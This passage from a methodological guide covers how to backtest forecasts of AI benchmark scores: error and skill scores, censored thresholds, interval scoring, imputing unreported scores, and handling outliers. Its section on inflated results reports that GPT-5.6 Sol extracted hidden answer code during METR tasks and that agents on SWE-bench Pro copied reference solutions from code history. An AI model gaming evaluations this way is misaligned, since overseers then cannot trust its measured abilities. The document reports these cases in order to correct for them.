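The raw line beats the logit line, even though its shape is wrong in the long run. The record stays in the middle of the scale, where a logistic curve is nearly straight. The raw line from month 18 would pass 100% just after month 32, so a tester interested in horizons of a year or more should expect the ranking to change. Three forecasts are too few to settle which line is better even at six months, but they show why a method should be compared with more than a no-change forecast.

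The tester also has to specify which straight line to use as a comparison. The drift method in *Evaluating forecast accuracy* draws a line through the first and last observations. Applied to the monthly frontier, it starts from the current score and adds the average monthly rise so far. Its forecasts are 28%, 51.5% and 76%, with an average miss of 8.5 points. If the tester had used only this straight line, the logit line would have scored better.

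### The skill score

The skill score expresses such a comparison as one number:

skill = 1 − (method's average error / simple forecast's average error)

The logit line's skill against the no-change forecast is 1 − 5.8 / 16.7, or about 0.65, meaning its error is about 65% smaller. A perfect method scores 1, a method that matches the simple forecast scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Against the raw line, the logit line's skill is about −0.8, so its error is larger than the raw line's.

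A skill score therefore means little unless the tester names both the comparison forecast and the error measure. On the same three forecasts, the line's skill against the no-change forecast is 0.63 with RMSE but 0.86 with mean squared error.

Pimpale and colleagues compared their six methods only with one another, so their results don't show how much any of them improved on a forecast of no change. But one of the six was a logistic curve in release date, which is a straight line on the logit scale. Its RMSE on frontier models was 12.5 points. The best method, which first forecast a general measure of capability and then converted it into a benchmark score, had an RMSE of 8.2 points, giving it a skill of 0.34 against the logistic curve.

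An alternative is to divide each miss by the simple forecast's miss at the same origin and summarise the ratios. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, compared error measures on 191 economic series. They found RMSE unreliable for comparing accuracy across series, and recommended the median of these ratios for choosing a method when few series are available. The mean of the ratios is unsafe for frontier scores because the simple forecast's miss can be zero. In the invented record, the no-change forecast from month 16 has a miss of zero, which makes the line's ratio infinite. Dividing the line's average miss by the no-change forecast's average miss avoids this, unless the frontier never moved in any test window.

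### Error in score and error in date

Many people want to know when models will reach a given score. A fitted curve also gives that date, but its error in months can look very different from its error in points. In the invented example, the line projected from month 12 reaches 50% at month 12.4. The first score above 50% arrives in month 15, so the forecast date is 2.6 months early. The line is only 2.3 points too high in month 15, but it is 13.6 points too high in month 14, before the new model arrives.

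The same error in the score produces a larger error in the date where the curve is flatter. The invented curve rises 2.8 points a month at a score of 50% and about half a point a month at 95%. A one-point error in the score therefore moves the predicted date by less than two weeks at 50% and by nearly two months at 95%.

Date errors are also lopsided. From month 12, the line reaches 90% in month 32. If the line still passed through the average point of its data, at month 4.5, a slope 25% steeper would bring that date forward by 5.5 months, but a slope 25% shallower would delay it by more than nine. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for agents with the best scaffolds is similarly lopsided. It put 90% on SWE-bench Verified at around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, or five months earlier to eighteen months later. An average of date errors can therefore depend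 heavily on a few scores reached much later than forecast, which is a reason to report the median as well.

The no-change forecast never reaches a higher threshold, so it has no date to score, and the raw line can take its place. From month 12, the raw line reaches 50% at month 13.2, which is 1.8 months early and again better than the logit line.

### Thresholds not yet crossed

The invented record ends in month 24 with the frontier at 74%. The logit line from month 12 does as follows on four thresholds:

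| Threshold | Forecast month | First score above it | Date error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.4 | 15 | 2.6 months early |
| 60% | 16.0 | 16 | none |
| 70% | 19.9 | 23 | 3.1 months early |
| 75% | 22.2 | not by month 24 | at least 1.8 months early |

Statisticians call the last case right-censored because the tester knows only that the event comes after the end of the record. Leaving it out gives an average error of 1.9 months. If a model first passed 75% in month 30, that forecast's error would be 7.8 months and the average would rise to 3.4 months. Leaving out such cases biases the average in favor of overly optimistic methods, because the thresholds still uncrossed tend to be the ones where progress was slower than forecast.

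Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. Qi, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *An Effective Meaningful Way to Evaluate Survival Models*, took real patient data with known event times, hid some of those times, and checked which error measures came closest to the true error. They warn against excluding censored patients. They also criticise the one-sided error, which counts only the part of a miss that is already certain, such as the 1.8 months in the table. It never exceeds the true error, and a method can exploit it by forecasting very late dates. For example, a forecast that a score of 80% will arrive in a hundred years would currently have a one-sided error of zero.

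Qi and colleagues prefer to estimate a stand-in date for each censored patient, based on how much that patient changes the group's estimated average survival time. This method ranked models accurately and often came close to the true error. It is harder to justify for a single benchmark, which has only a few thresholds that are always crossed in the same order. A tester with so little data would do better to report the errors for crossed thresholds and list the uncrossed thresholds separately with their minimum errors.

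A fixed deadline avoids the problem. The tester can ask whether the frontier will pass 75% by month 24 and count "no" as a result. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test. Its example is a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so in a 2025 test that kept only settled questions, the answer could only be no. Dropping uncrossed thresholds creates the opposite bias, because only questions with the answer "yes" remain. Forecasting the score on a fixed date also avoids censoring, because the frontier always has a value.

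### Scoring ranges and probabilities

A forecast range should have the right width as well as the right centre. Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges, and for 80% intervals it should be about 80%. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, found that the 80% intervals of two influenza models covered 88% and 100% of outcomes, so both models' intervals were somewhat too wide.

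How an interval's endpoints are treated matters more for frontier scores than for influenza. The formula in *GrowthPredict*, a toolbox for forecasting growth curves, counts an outcome as covered only if it lies strictly between the bounds. A sensible interval for a frontier score often starts at the current score, since the frontier can't fall. If no model then sets a record, the outcome equals the lower bound, and the strict formula counts it as a miss. The tester should therefore count outcomes at the endpoints as inside the interval.

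Coverage alone is easy to satisfy, because an interval from 0% to 100% never misses. The pinball loss also penalises width. It scores a quantile, a value that the forecaster expects the outcome to fall below with a stated probability q:

- if the outcome is above the quantile, the loss is 2 × q × the distance
- if the outcome is below it, the loss is 2 × (1 − q) × the distance

For a 90% quantile, each point above costs nine times as much as each point below, since the outcome should exceed it only one time in ten. At the median, the loss is simply the absolute error. (Some writers leave out the factor of 2.)

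Suppose three forecasters at month 12 of the invented record all give a median of 65% for month 18 but different 80% intervals, and the outcome is 62%. For the forecaster whose interval runs from 55% to 75%, the losses are 2 × 0.1 × 7 = 1.4 at the 10% quantile, 3.0 at the median and 2 × 0.1 × 13 = 2.6 at the 90% quantile. The average loss is 2.3.

| 80% interval | Contains 62%? | Loss at 10% quantile | Loss at median | Loss at 90% quantile | Average |
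|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64% to 66% | no | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 55% to 75% | yes | 1.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 35% to 95% | yes | 5.4 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 5.0 |

The widest interval contains the outcome but has by far the worst loss. Its lower end is below 41%, the frontier score at the time, so it includes scores that the frontier could not take.

Averaging the loss over every quantile from 0 to 1, instead of just three, gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). An equivalent definition is

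CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

where F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, y is the actual outcome, and the second term is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. For a forecast of a single value, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so a tester can compare a full distribution directly with the no-change forecast. The skill score also works with CRPS in place of the average error. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* used it to compare each team with the combined forecast of all the teams, a much harder comparison than no change.

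Both the pinball loss and the CRPS are proper scores, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The logarithmic score, based on the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper, but it penalises large misses differently. Bracher and colleagues compared two forecasts of a case count, one centred on 60 and a narrower one centred on 80. The actual count was 190. The first forecast did better on the logarithmic score, because its wider spread made 190 slightly less implausible. The second did better on a weighted average of interval scores, which approximates the CRPS, because it was closer. It scored 88.9 against 105.3 for the first, where lower is better, according to a 2022 *Correction* to the paper. For planning, closeness is usually more useful. If the main concern is a forecaster who rules out large jumps, the logarithmic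 score is the stricter test, since an outcome given zero probability receives an infinite penalty.

### Averages across horizons and benchmarks

A short record provides many more forecasts at short horizons than at long ones. With monthly origins from month 6, the invented record allows 16 forecasts three months ahead but only one 18 months ahead. Suppose two methods had these average misses, in points:

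| Horizon | Forecasts | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 months | 13 | 4 | 6 |
| 12 months | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| 18 months | 1 | 25 | 8 |
| All forecasts together | 37 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

Method A has the better overall average, although its error at 18 months is three times the other method's. When each horizon has the same number of forecasts, the average can be distorted in the opposite direction, because long-horizon scores tend to vary more and can dominate it, as Bracher and colleagues warn. Reporting a separate average for each horizon, along with the number of forecasts behind it, avoids both problems. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that some of their test windows lasted only two months, leaving them little evidence about longer periods, yet they forecast almost a year ahead, to January 2026.

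Averaging across benchmarks causes a similar problem. On a saturated benchmark, almost any method will miss by a point or less. If eight such benchmarks have misses of one point and two active ones have misses of 20, the average is 4.8, which is typical of neither group. Averaging skill scores instead of misses gives each benchmark equal weight, but a benchmark that barely moved can then produce extreme values.

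*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 100 forecasting tasks, limits how much any one task can affect the overall score in two ways. It divides each method's error by a simple forecast's and takes the geometric mean of the ratios, so that halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out. It also limits the ratios to between 0.01 and 100. With only ten benchmarks, a single extreme ratio can still determine the result. A method with 50% more error than the simple forecast on nine benchmarks, and a ratio of 0.01 on the tenth, would have a positive overall skill (one minus this mean) of 0.09. *fev-bench* also reports a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a method has the smaller error, which would be 10% for this method against the simple forecast.

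## What should be done about missing scores?

A tester can average errors only over published scores. If a lab leaves out a poor result, the forecaster has less data to fit and the tester has one fewer outcome to check. Imputation fills the gap with an estimate, but whether it helps depends on why the score is missing.

### Three kinds of missingness

Write M for the pattern of gaps in a table of scores, O for everything the analyst can see, and U for the unseen scores. Statisticians distinguish three cases:

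- Scores are missing completely at random if the gaps depend on neither O nor U, so that P(M | O, U) = P(M). This would be true of an evaluator who can afford to test half of all new models and picks them by lottery.
- Scores are missing at random given the observed data if the gaps depend only on O, so that P(M | O, U) = P(M | O). An evaluator might test nine in ten of the models that scored above 80% on an easier public test, and one in ten of the rest.
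- Scores are missing not at random if the gaps depend on U even after the analyst has allowed for O. This happens when a lab runs a benchmark, dislikes the result and leaves it out of the announcement.

If a lottery decides which models are tested, the published scores are a smaller but fair sample. If an evaluator favours models that did well on an easier test, the published scores are too high on average, but an analyst can correct for that by comparing models with similar results on the easier test. This correction doesn't work when labs withhold bad results. Suppose two models have the same scores on every test published for both, but only one has a result on SWE-bench Verified. If the other model's lab withheld a bad result, using the published score as an estimate would overestimate the missing one. The analyst can't tell from the table whether the lab withheld a result or never ran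 the test.

Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, measured how much the reason for a gap affects how well it can be filled. They took 12 complete data tables on subjects such as wine and California housing, hid roughly 10% to 50% of the values under rules matching the three cases, and compared ways of filling them back in. The errors below are in units of the spread of the hidden values, so guessing their average every time would give an error of 1.

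| Method | Completely at random | At random given observed data | Not at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-Impute (a few factors explain the whole table) | 0.69 | 0.92 | 2.19 |
| Nearest neighbours (copy from similar rows) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.01 |
| MatrixFormer (their own neural network) | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.54 |

MatrixFormer does best in the last column, perhaps because its training tables included gaps that depended on the hidden values. Part of the rise in that column comes from the unit of measurement. When a rule hides mostly high values, the hidden values are similar to one another, so an error of the same size counts for more. These tables contain no benchmark scores, so the exact ratios may not hold for them.

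### Who gets tested, and what companies disclose

Evaluators concentrate on prominent models. In Costa's audit, 26 of the 27 closed systems had a METR time horizon, but no open-weight system did. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that their table of public scores over-represented popular models on popular benchmarks, and that newer models often had results on different benchmarks from older ones. On the capability scale in *The Price of Intelligence*, the typical standard error falls from 0.187 among the weakest fifth of models to 0.084 among the strongest fifth, as one would expect if stronger models had more results.

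An analyst can partly allow for gaps related to a model's release date, developer or general strength, because these are visible. Deliberate omissions are harder to handle, and outsiders can't count them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites work by Singh and colleagues showing that selective reporting of commercial models' results distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences between answers.

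Companies also withhold information about how they built their models. In Costa's audit, 19 of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate, which left only seven systems with both a compute estimate and a time horizon.

Missing compute values may not be random, even after the analyst accounts for a system's release year and whether it is open, because a company may keep quiet about a training run that was unusually large or unusually small. Even if no company did so, the audit contains no closed 2026 system with known compute from which to estimate the others. Costa judges these gaps "unlikely to be ignorable", meaning that an analyst can't safely leave the reasons for them out of the model, and asks forecasters to state what they assume about those reasons.

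### Dropping incomplete models

The simplest remedy is to use only models with every score the method needs. This is unbiased if scores are missing completely at random, but it can discard most of the record. Even after Zeng and Papailiopoulos had removed the most thinly covered models and benchmarks, leaving 84 models, the largest complete blocks they found were these:

| Benchmarks required | Models with all of them |
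|---|---|
| 4 | 42 |
| 7 | 11 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 13 | 6 |

The models that remain are not typical either, since a model with thirteen published results is usually a prominent one.

Dropping thinly covered cases can also make a method look better than it is. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos raised the minimum number of models per benchmark from 8 to 16, their median error fell from 4.6 points to 3.8, but the number of scores fell by almost half. Some of the gain may come from learning from a fuller table, and some from no longer predicting the hardest cases. Ho and colleagues varied their minimum of four benchmark scores per model and got very similar results. A tester should also vary the minimum, and describe the results as applying to well-covered models.

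### Carrying values forward and interpolating

For a frontier score, carrying the last value forward needs no assumption about the gaps, because the target counts only publicly reported scores.

But carrying the best score forward can create a false plateau. Labs may stop reporting an old benchmark when a harder one becomes popular, and its best published score will then stay flat even if newer models could beat it. A forecast of no change will look very accurate as a result. A tester can guard against this by counting the new models with published scores in each test window, and by ending the data series when labs stop running the benchmark.

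Carrying a score forward means giving a model the same score as its predecessor. This is a reasonable baseline forecast, but a poor way to fill gaps in training data. It records zero progress wherever a lab skipped a benchmark, which makes the fitted trend too flat if the untested models had improved.

Interpolation fills a gap by drawing a line between the results on either side, so it uses a result from after the gap. In the invented record from the earlier sections, the frontier stayed at 41% from month 9 until a model reached 55% in month 15. Interpolating gives 48% for month 12, a score that no model had reached. A no-change forecast from 48% misses the month-18 outcome of 62% by 14 points, while one from the actual frontier of 41% misses by 21. Adding the interpolated point to the logit line's data reduces that line's error from 3.3 points to 2.4. Both improvements come from the month-15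 score, which was published three months after the forecast origin.

Interpolation is acceptable for drawing a chart of past progress, but not for preparing a backtest. *The Price of Intelligence* records 601 gaps in its history of AI prices and interpolates none of them.

### Matrix completion

A model's missing score can also be estimated from its scores on other benchmarks and from other models' scores. Matrix completion does this for a whole table at once, with models as rows and benchmarks as columns. It assumes that a few underlying factors explain most of the variation in the scores.

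Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a method of this kind called BenchPress. To collect the data, they started with a few prominent models, read the developers' announcements and technical reports, added every rival model mentioned, and repeated this until no new names appeared. They then filled some gaps from public leaderboards. By May 2026 they had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with 4,493 of the 59,408 cells (7.6%) filled. They merged near-duplicates and required at least 15 scores per model and 8 per benchmark. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled.

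BenchPress converts percentage scores to logits and rescales each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then predicts the rescaled score of model m on benchmark b as

x(m, b) = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The offsets account for generally strong models and generally easy benchmarks. The numbers u₁ and u₂ describe the model, and v₁ and v₂ describe the benchmark. Their products, u₁v₁ and u₂v₂, capture patterns that the offsets miss, such as a model being unusually good at coding. Because there are two products, this part of the prediction has rank 2. The fitting procedure solves for the models' numbers while holding the benchmarks' fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats. It applies a small penalty to large values. Finally, it converts the predictions back to percentages.

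Two factors gave lower errors on hidden scores than one factor or more than two. They also explained over 90% of the variation in each block with no missing scores, although the block with the most benchmarks covered only six models.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested the method by hiding a random half of each model's known scores and predicting them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. An August 2026 update had 283 models and 712 benchmarks, with about 4% of its cells filled. Filtering it the same way left 129 models and 253 benchmarks, with 15.0% of the cells filled, and the median error was 4.4 points.

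Saha and colleagues used a February 2026 version of the BenchPress data to predict scores for models absent from the training data, after revealing each model's available results on up to 15 chosen benchmarks. They measured root mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight. MatrixFormer's error was 0.91 standard deviations, while a form of ridge regression had an error of 1.18, about as bad as guessing each benchmark's average. The results suggest that some scores remain hard to predict even when many others are known, though this test did not include the BenchPress method itself.

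Hiding scores at random also lets BenchPress use a model's successors to help predict that model's scores. The stricter test on 27 new releases avoids this by training BenchPress only on earlier models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 that November, and revealed a few of each model's scores at random.

| Scores revealed | Median error, in points |
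|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 |
| 5 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 2.57 |

Part of the improvement is an artefact of counting revealed scores as predictions with zero error. For a model with 21 published scores, the fewest the test allowed, revealing ten gives ten zeros and eleven real errors, so the median is the smallest real error. With 41 published scores and ten revealed, the median is the eleventh smallest of 31 real errors. The error with one revealed score is barely affected, and it is twice the error from random hiding. The cutoff was also based on each model's release date, so the training data could include scores published after the cutoff for older models.

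This test is closer to a backtest than hiding scores at random is. It measures how well a forecaster could fill in the rest of a new model's results on release day, when some are already known, which is a different task from forecasting a trend.

### A capability index

A capability index fills gaps with a simpler model of the table. The index of Ho and colleagues predicts a score from the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and the benchmark's slope α:

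score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function. With fitted values of C, D and α, the formula gives an expected score for any pair, including pairs nobody has tested.

The formula can compare models that share no benchmark if other models connect them. Suppose model A has a score only on benchmark 1, model B has a score only on benchmark 2, and model L has scores on both. For simplicity, let both slopes be 1.

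| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% (logit 1) | not run |
| Model L | 50% (logit 0) | 88% (logit 2) |
| Model B | not run | 50% (logit 0) |

A is one unit above L on test 1, and L is two units above B on test 2. So A is three units above B, although they never took the same test. The missing scores should therefore be a logit of 3 (about 95%) for A on test 2 and a logit of −2 (about 12%) for B on test 1.

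The comparison depends entirely on L. If a better scaffold had raised L's score on test 2 from 88% to 94%, the estimated gap between A and B would have grown from 3 units to 3.75. With real data the slopes are also unknown, and one linking model isn't enough to estimate them, so Ho and colleagues need many models that each took several benchmarks. They fit all the scores together by least squares, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

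The zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary. Predicted scores stay the same if the same amount is added to every C and D, or if every C and D is doubled and the slopes are halved. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A tester who refits the index at each forecast origin has to fix the scale the same way each time, or a change of scale would look like a forecast error.

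Almost all early scores on a new benchmark lie on the flat part of the curve near 0%, and Ho and colleagues think this makes the benchmark's estimated difficulty too high. Imputed scores for stronger models would then be too low. This problem will recur in a backtest, because most benchmarks were new and hard at some of its forecast origins.

An index can also rank models reliably while getting the distances between them wrong. *The Price of Intelligence* links older and newer models through ten anchor benchmarks, and finds signs that models may have trained on the questions of six of them. Removing those six barely changed the ranking, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. But it changed the distances between models, and under one treatment of measurement error this reduced the estimated yearly fall in quality-adjusted prices from about 53% to 30%. A trend fitted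 to an index also depends on those distances. Developers supplied 40% of the scores on the anchors, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks, so their reporting choices most affect the benchmarks to which the index is most sensitive.

### Why hidden scores can't stand in for unreported ones

Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured the 4.6-point error on published scores that they had hidden. It would also apply to unpublished scores if labs chose what to publish at random. The invented example below shows how far off it could be if they don't.

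Eight models are equally strong on every other benchmark. On a new one they score 45%, 50%, 55%, 60%, 62%, 64%, 66% and 68%, but their labs publish only scores of 60% or more. A researcher estimates each missing score as the average of the five published ones, 64%. To check this method, the researcher hides each published score in turn and predicts it from the other four. The errors average 3 points. For the three withheld scores, however, the estimate is too high by 19, 14 and 9 points, an average of 14. Repeating the check with more random splits wouldn't reveal the problem, because the check never includes the withheld scores.

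Unreported scores also tend to be hard to predict for other reasons. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that BenchPress did worse on models with few known scores, on benchmarks with few tested models, and on weaker models. Thin coverage can also make benchmarks look strongly related by chance. Scores on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of web research, have a correlation of 0.99, but only five models have both scores, all of them frontier models. BenchPress can give a 90% prediction interval for each estimate, but the width of these intervals is also based on published scores that its developers held out.

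A better check is for the tester to compare an imputed score with the result an outside evaluator later gets on a benchmark that the lab left out. This works best when the evaluator chose the model without regard to how well it was likely to do. Some of the difference will come from the evaluator's prompts and scaffold, so the tester should make the same comparison on scores that the lab did publish and subtract the typical difference found there.

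### Filling gaps inside a backtest

The tester should impute afresh at each origin, using only scores that were public by then. The same limit applies to the final fit and to the choices made before it, such as how to rescale each benchmark, how many scores to require per model, and how many factors to use, since these all depend on the data. If only three models had taken a benchmark by the origin, the tester shouldn't include it on the strength of twenty more that took it later. Asking a language model to fill the gaps is also risky. GPT-5.5's median error on hidden scores was 3.5 points when Zeng and Papailiopoulos showed it the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 points when they concealed them, so it may have been recalling published results when it could see the names.

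Testers should never use an imputed value as the outcome. If BenchPress supplied the missing outcomes, a forecasting method built on similar factors would score well just by agreeing with BenchPress. When the target has no recorded score, testers should leave the forecast unscored and report the number of unscored forecasts for each method.

Forecasts should also account for the uncertainty in imputed inputs. A method that treats an estimate of 70% as a measured score will produce intervals that are too narrow. *The Price of Intelligence* instead draws 20 plausible capability values for each model, repeats the whole analysis with each draw, and combines the results. A backtester can do the same and pool the 20 forecasts. The standard errors on the paper's capability scale range from 0.033 to 3.337, so the draws will barely differ for some models and will be far apart for others.

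The draws should reflect everything known at the forecast origin, including past values of the quantity being forecast. The draws in *The Price of Intelligence* ignored prices, which weakened the estimated link between capability and price to 61% of its strength without the draws. Filling most of a table and then fitting a second method to it can do more damage. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried this with an existing method that needs a nearly complete set of benchmarks. Its median error was 5.9 points when they filled gaps only in the eight best-covered benchmarks, and 12.2 points when they filled the whole table first.

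Finally, the tester should rerun the backtest assuming that the missing scores are worse than the imputed ones. Suppose a new model's developer publishes scores with logits of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 on three benchmarks but omits two others that rival developers report. If every benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the model's capability is the average logit, 1.0, and the forecast for a sixth such benchmark is 73%. The table shows how both numbers change if the two missing scores were worse than that capability implies.

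| Assumed shortfall of the two missing results, in logits | Assumed missing scores | Estimated capability | Forecast for the sixth benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 1.0 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 | 65% |

The first row gives the same forecast as ignoring the gaps, since scores imputed from the index add no information to it. Missing scores that outsiders later filled in can suggest a realistic shortfall. If there are none, the tester can increase the shortfall until the ranking of the forecasting methods changes, and report the value at which that happens. If one method leads only when the shortfall is below 0.2 logits, a modest amount of selective reporting could explain its lead. It is less clear whether undisclosed training compute tends to be above or below the estimate, so the tester should try values in both directions.

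## What should be done about outliers and conflicting scores?

A score far above its neighbours may be a recording error, an inflated result, the product of a different evaluation setup, or a real advance. Only recording errors and inflated results should be removed. A score from a different setup belongs in a separate series, and a real advance should stay in the record because it is what the forecaster is supposed to predict.

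### Four causes of a surprising score

Recording errors include typing mistakes, scores credited to the wrong model and faults in calculation. METR (2026) described a fault in its own calculation of time horizons, which until March 2026 included a penalty term that flattened each model's curve of success against task length. This tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, which made the trend look too steep. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A tester who can recover the correct value, as METR could, should replace the wrong one instead of deleting it.

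An inflated result overstates what a model can do, usually because the model saw test answers in training or because an agent cheated. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Developers can also cheat. Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed an agent called OB-1 from the leaderboard for their benchmark of command-line tasks because the agent's program file contained encrypted solutions.

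Exposure to a benchmark's tasks in training is harder to remove from a record. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test that used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Deleting one model's score would not help when every frontier model tested has seen some of the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and a tester can likewise end the series at a stated date.

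OpenAI's o3 model received conflicting scores on FrontierMath under different test setups. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, when most rival models solved about 2%. Epoch AI's own test in April 2025 gave about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* points out that the earlier test used a prerelease version of the model and that the set of problems had changed in between, so both scores can be correct. Even the lower score was well above the rivals' 2%, so deleting o3 as an outlier would have removed a real advance from the record.

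METR had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6's scores reflected a real advance. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. When METR used only the private tasks, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7, which training on the public tasks could explain. The model succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts on four of the RE-Bench tasks, where its predecessor had managed 0% to 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any public task, and in Anthropic's published tests Opus 4.6 did unusually well on similar optimisation problems. METR concluded that the scores seemed legitimate and kept them. Some doubt remains because both pieces of evidence come from the developer, but suspicion alone is a poor reason to delete a score.

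### How far the setup moves a score

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold of Pimpale and colleagues and 62.2% in the best public scaffold. The gap is 1.2 logits, or nearly eleven months of progress at the pace of the invented record from the earlier sections. The simple scaffold gave the model a file editor and two ways to run code, and stopped it after 50 messages. The best scaffolds often have separate prompts for finding the bug and writing tests, and let the model retry. Repeating a test with identical prompts moves a score by only 1 to 3 points, according to Zeng and Papailiopoulos.

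*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found a similar gap on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Moving the same OpenAI model from the Codex scaffold to the Terminus 2 scaffold lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, so the time limit caused most of it. But on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro scores higher with Terminus 2 (74.4%) than with Google's own Gemini CLI (66.3%), so a tester can't correct for a scaffold by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

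A new version of a benchmark also changes the setup. Buchanan and her colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents, although the ranking hardly changed. If a tester joined the two versions into one series, the gain from the fixes would look like an improvement in the agents.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a large repair, a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. For its capability index, Epoch AI adjusts old scores for the known error rate. That rate was 43% for the main set of problems, so the highest possible score on that set was 57%, and an old score of 30% becomes 30 / 57, or about 53%. This assumes that no model earned credit on a flawed problem. When a model has scores on both versions, Epoch AI uses only the new one.

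### Which report to believe

When several sources report different scores for the same model, the tester needs a rule for choosing between them. Three are in use.

For its index, Epoch AI takes the highest score across settings such as reasoning effort, because it aims to capture the upper end of what each model can do. But the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. If reports vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 2 points, the higher of two reports will be 1.1 points too high on average, and the highest of five will be 2.3 points too high. Taking the highest score therefore favors heavily tested models, and it also selects an inflated report whenever there is one.

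BenchPress, the matrix-completion project of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, ranks its sources in a fixed order: the developer's release announcement, then its system card, technical report and model card, and finally public leaderboards. If sources tie, it uses the more recent report. Anyone can reproduce these choices, but the order favours developers, who have the most to gain from a high score. The project also keeps the scores it rejects, so a tester can rerun a backtest with a different order. For GPT-5.2 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it uses the 100% in OpenAI's announcement and keeps the 99% from a model card as an alternative. By August 2026 it had 2,756 such alternatives alongside 8,713 main scores.

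The third option is to accept only scores from one uniform setup. In Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* tests, models have no network access and can't see any changes made to the code after the original fault report. SWE-bench has a "Bash Only" leaderboard for comparing models instead of whole systems. A uniform setup can also prevent some cheating. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) found in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* that agents on the related SWE-bench Pro often cheated by looking up the reference solution in the code's history. But accepting only one setup means discarding data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos allowed mixed setups because a single one would have left them too few scores.

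The rule for choosing between conflicting scores can change the result threefold. According to the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath when it could use Python, but the model scored 11% with Epoch AI's scaffold. Taking the highest score or preferring the developer's announcement gives over 32%, while accepting only scores from Epoch AI's setup gives 11%.

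The choice between conflicting scores should depend on what is being forecast. A forecast of the best public result needs the highest credible score, whatever scaffold produced it, while a forecast of how fast the models themselves improve needs scores from a uniform setup. Pimpale and colleagues forecast both and kept two series, although their series of best results mixes many scaffolds, so some of its rise reflects better scaffolds. Switching rules partway through a series is the worst choice, because the switch can create a jump in the scores.

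### Why a frontier series is fragile

A frontier score is a running maximum, so a false high score stays in it until a higher one is reported. A false low score usually has no effect, because it sets no record. Errors in individual scores therefore mostly push the frontier upwards.

Suppose someone publishes a false 58% in month 8 of the invented record. It raises the average of all results up to month 12 from 29% to 33%, but it raises the frontier in month 12 from 41% to 58%. The false score remains the frontier until a model reaches 62% in month 16, and it hides two real new highs, 41% in month 9 and 55% in month 15. The table shows its effect on the forecast made in month 12 for month 18, when the frontier score is 62%.

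| | Clean record | With the false 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier points | 20%, 24%, 35%, 41% | 20%, 24%, 35%, 58% |
| Slope, in logits a month | 0.112 | 0.179 |
| Logit line's forecast | 65.3% | 85.2% |
| Line's miss | 3.3 points | 23.2 points |
| No-change forecast's miss | 21 points | 4 points |

The false score of 58% makes the line's forecast badly wrong. The no-change forecast looks excellent and beats the line only because 58% happens to be close to the later outcome.

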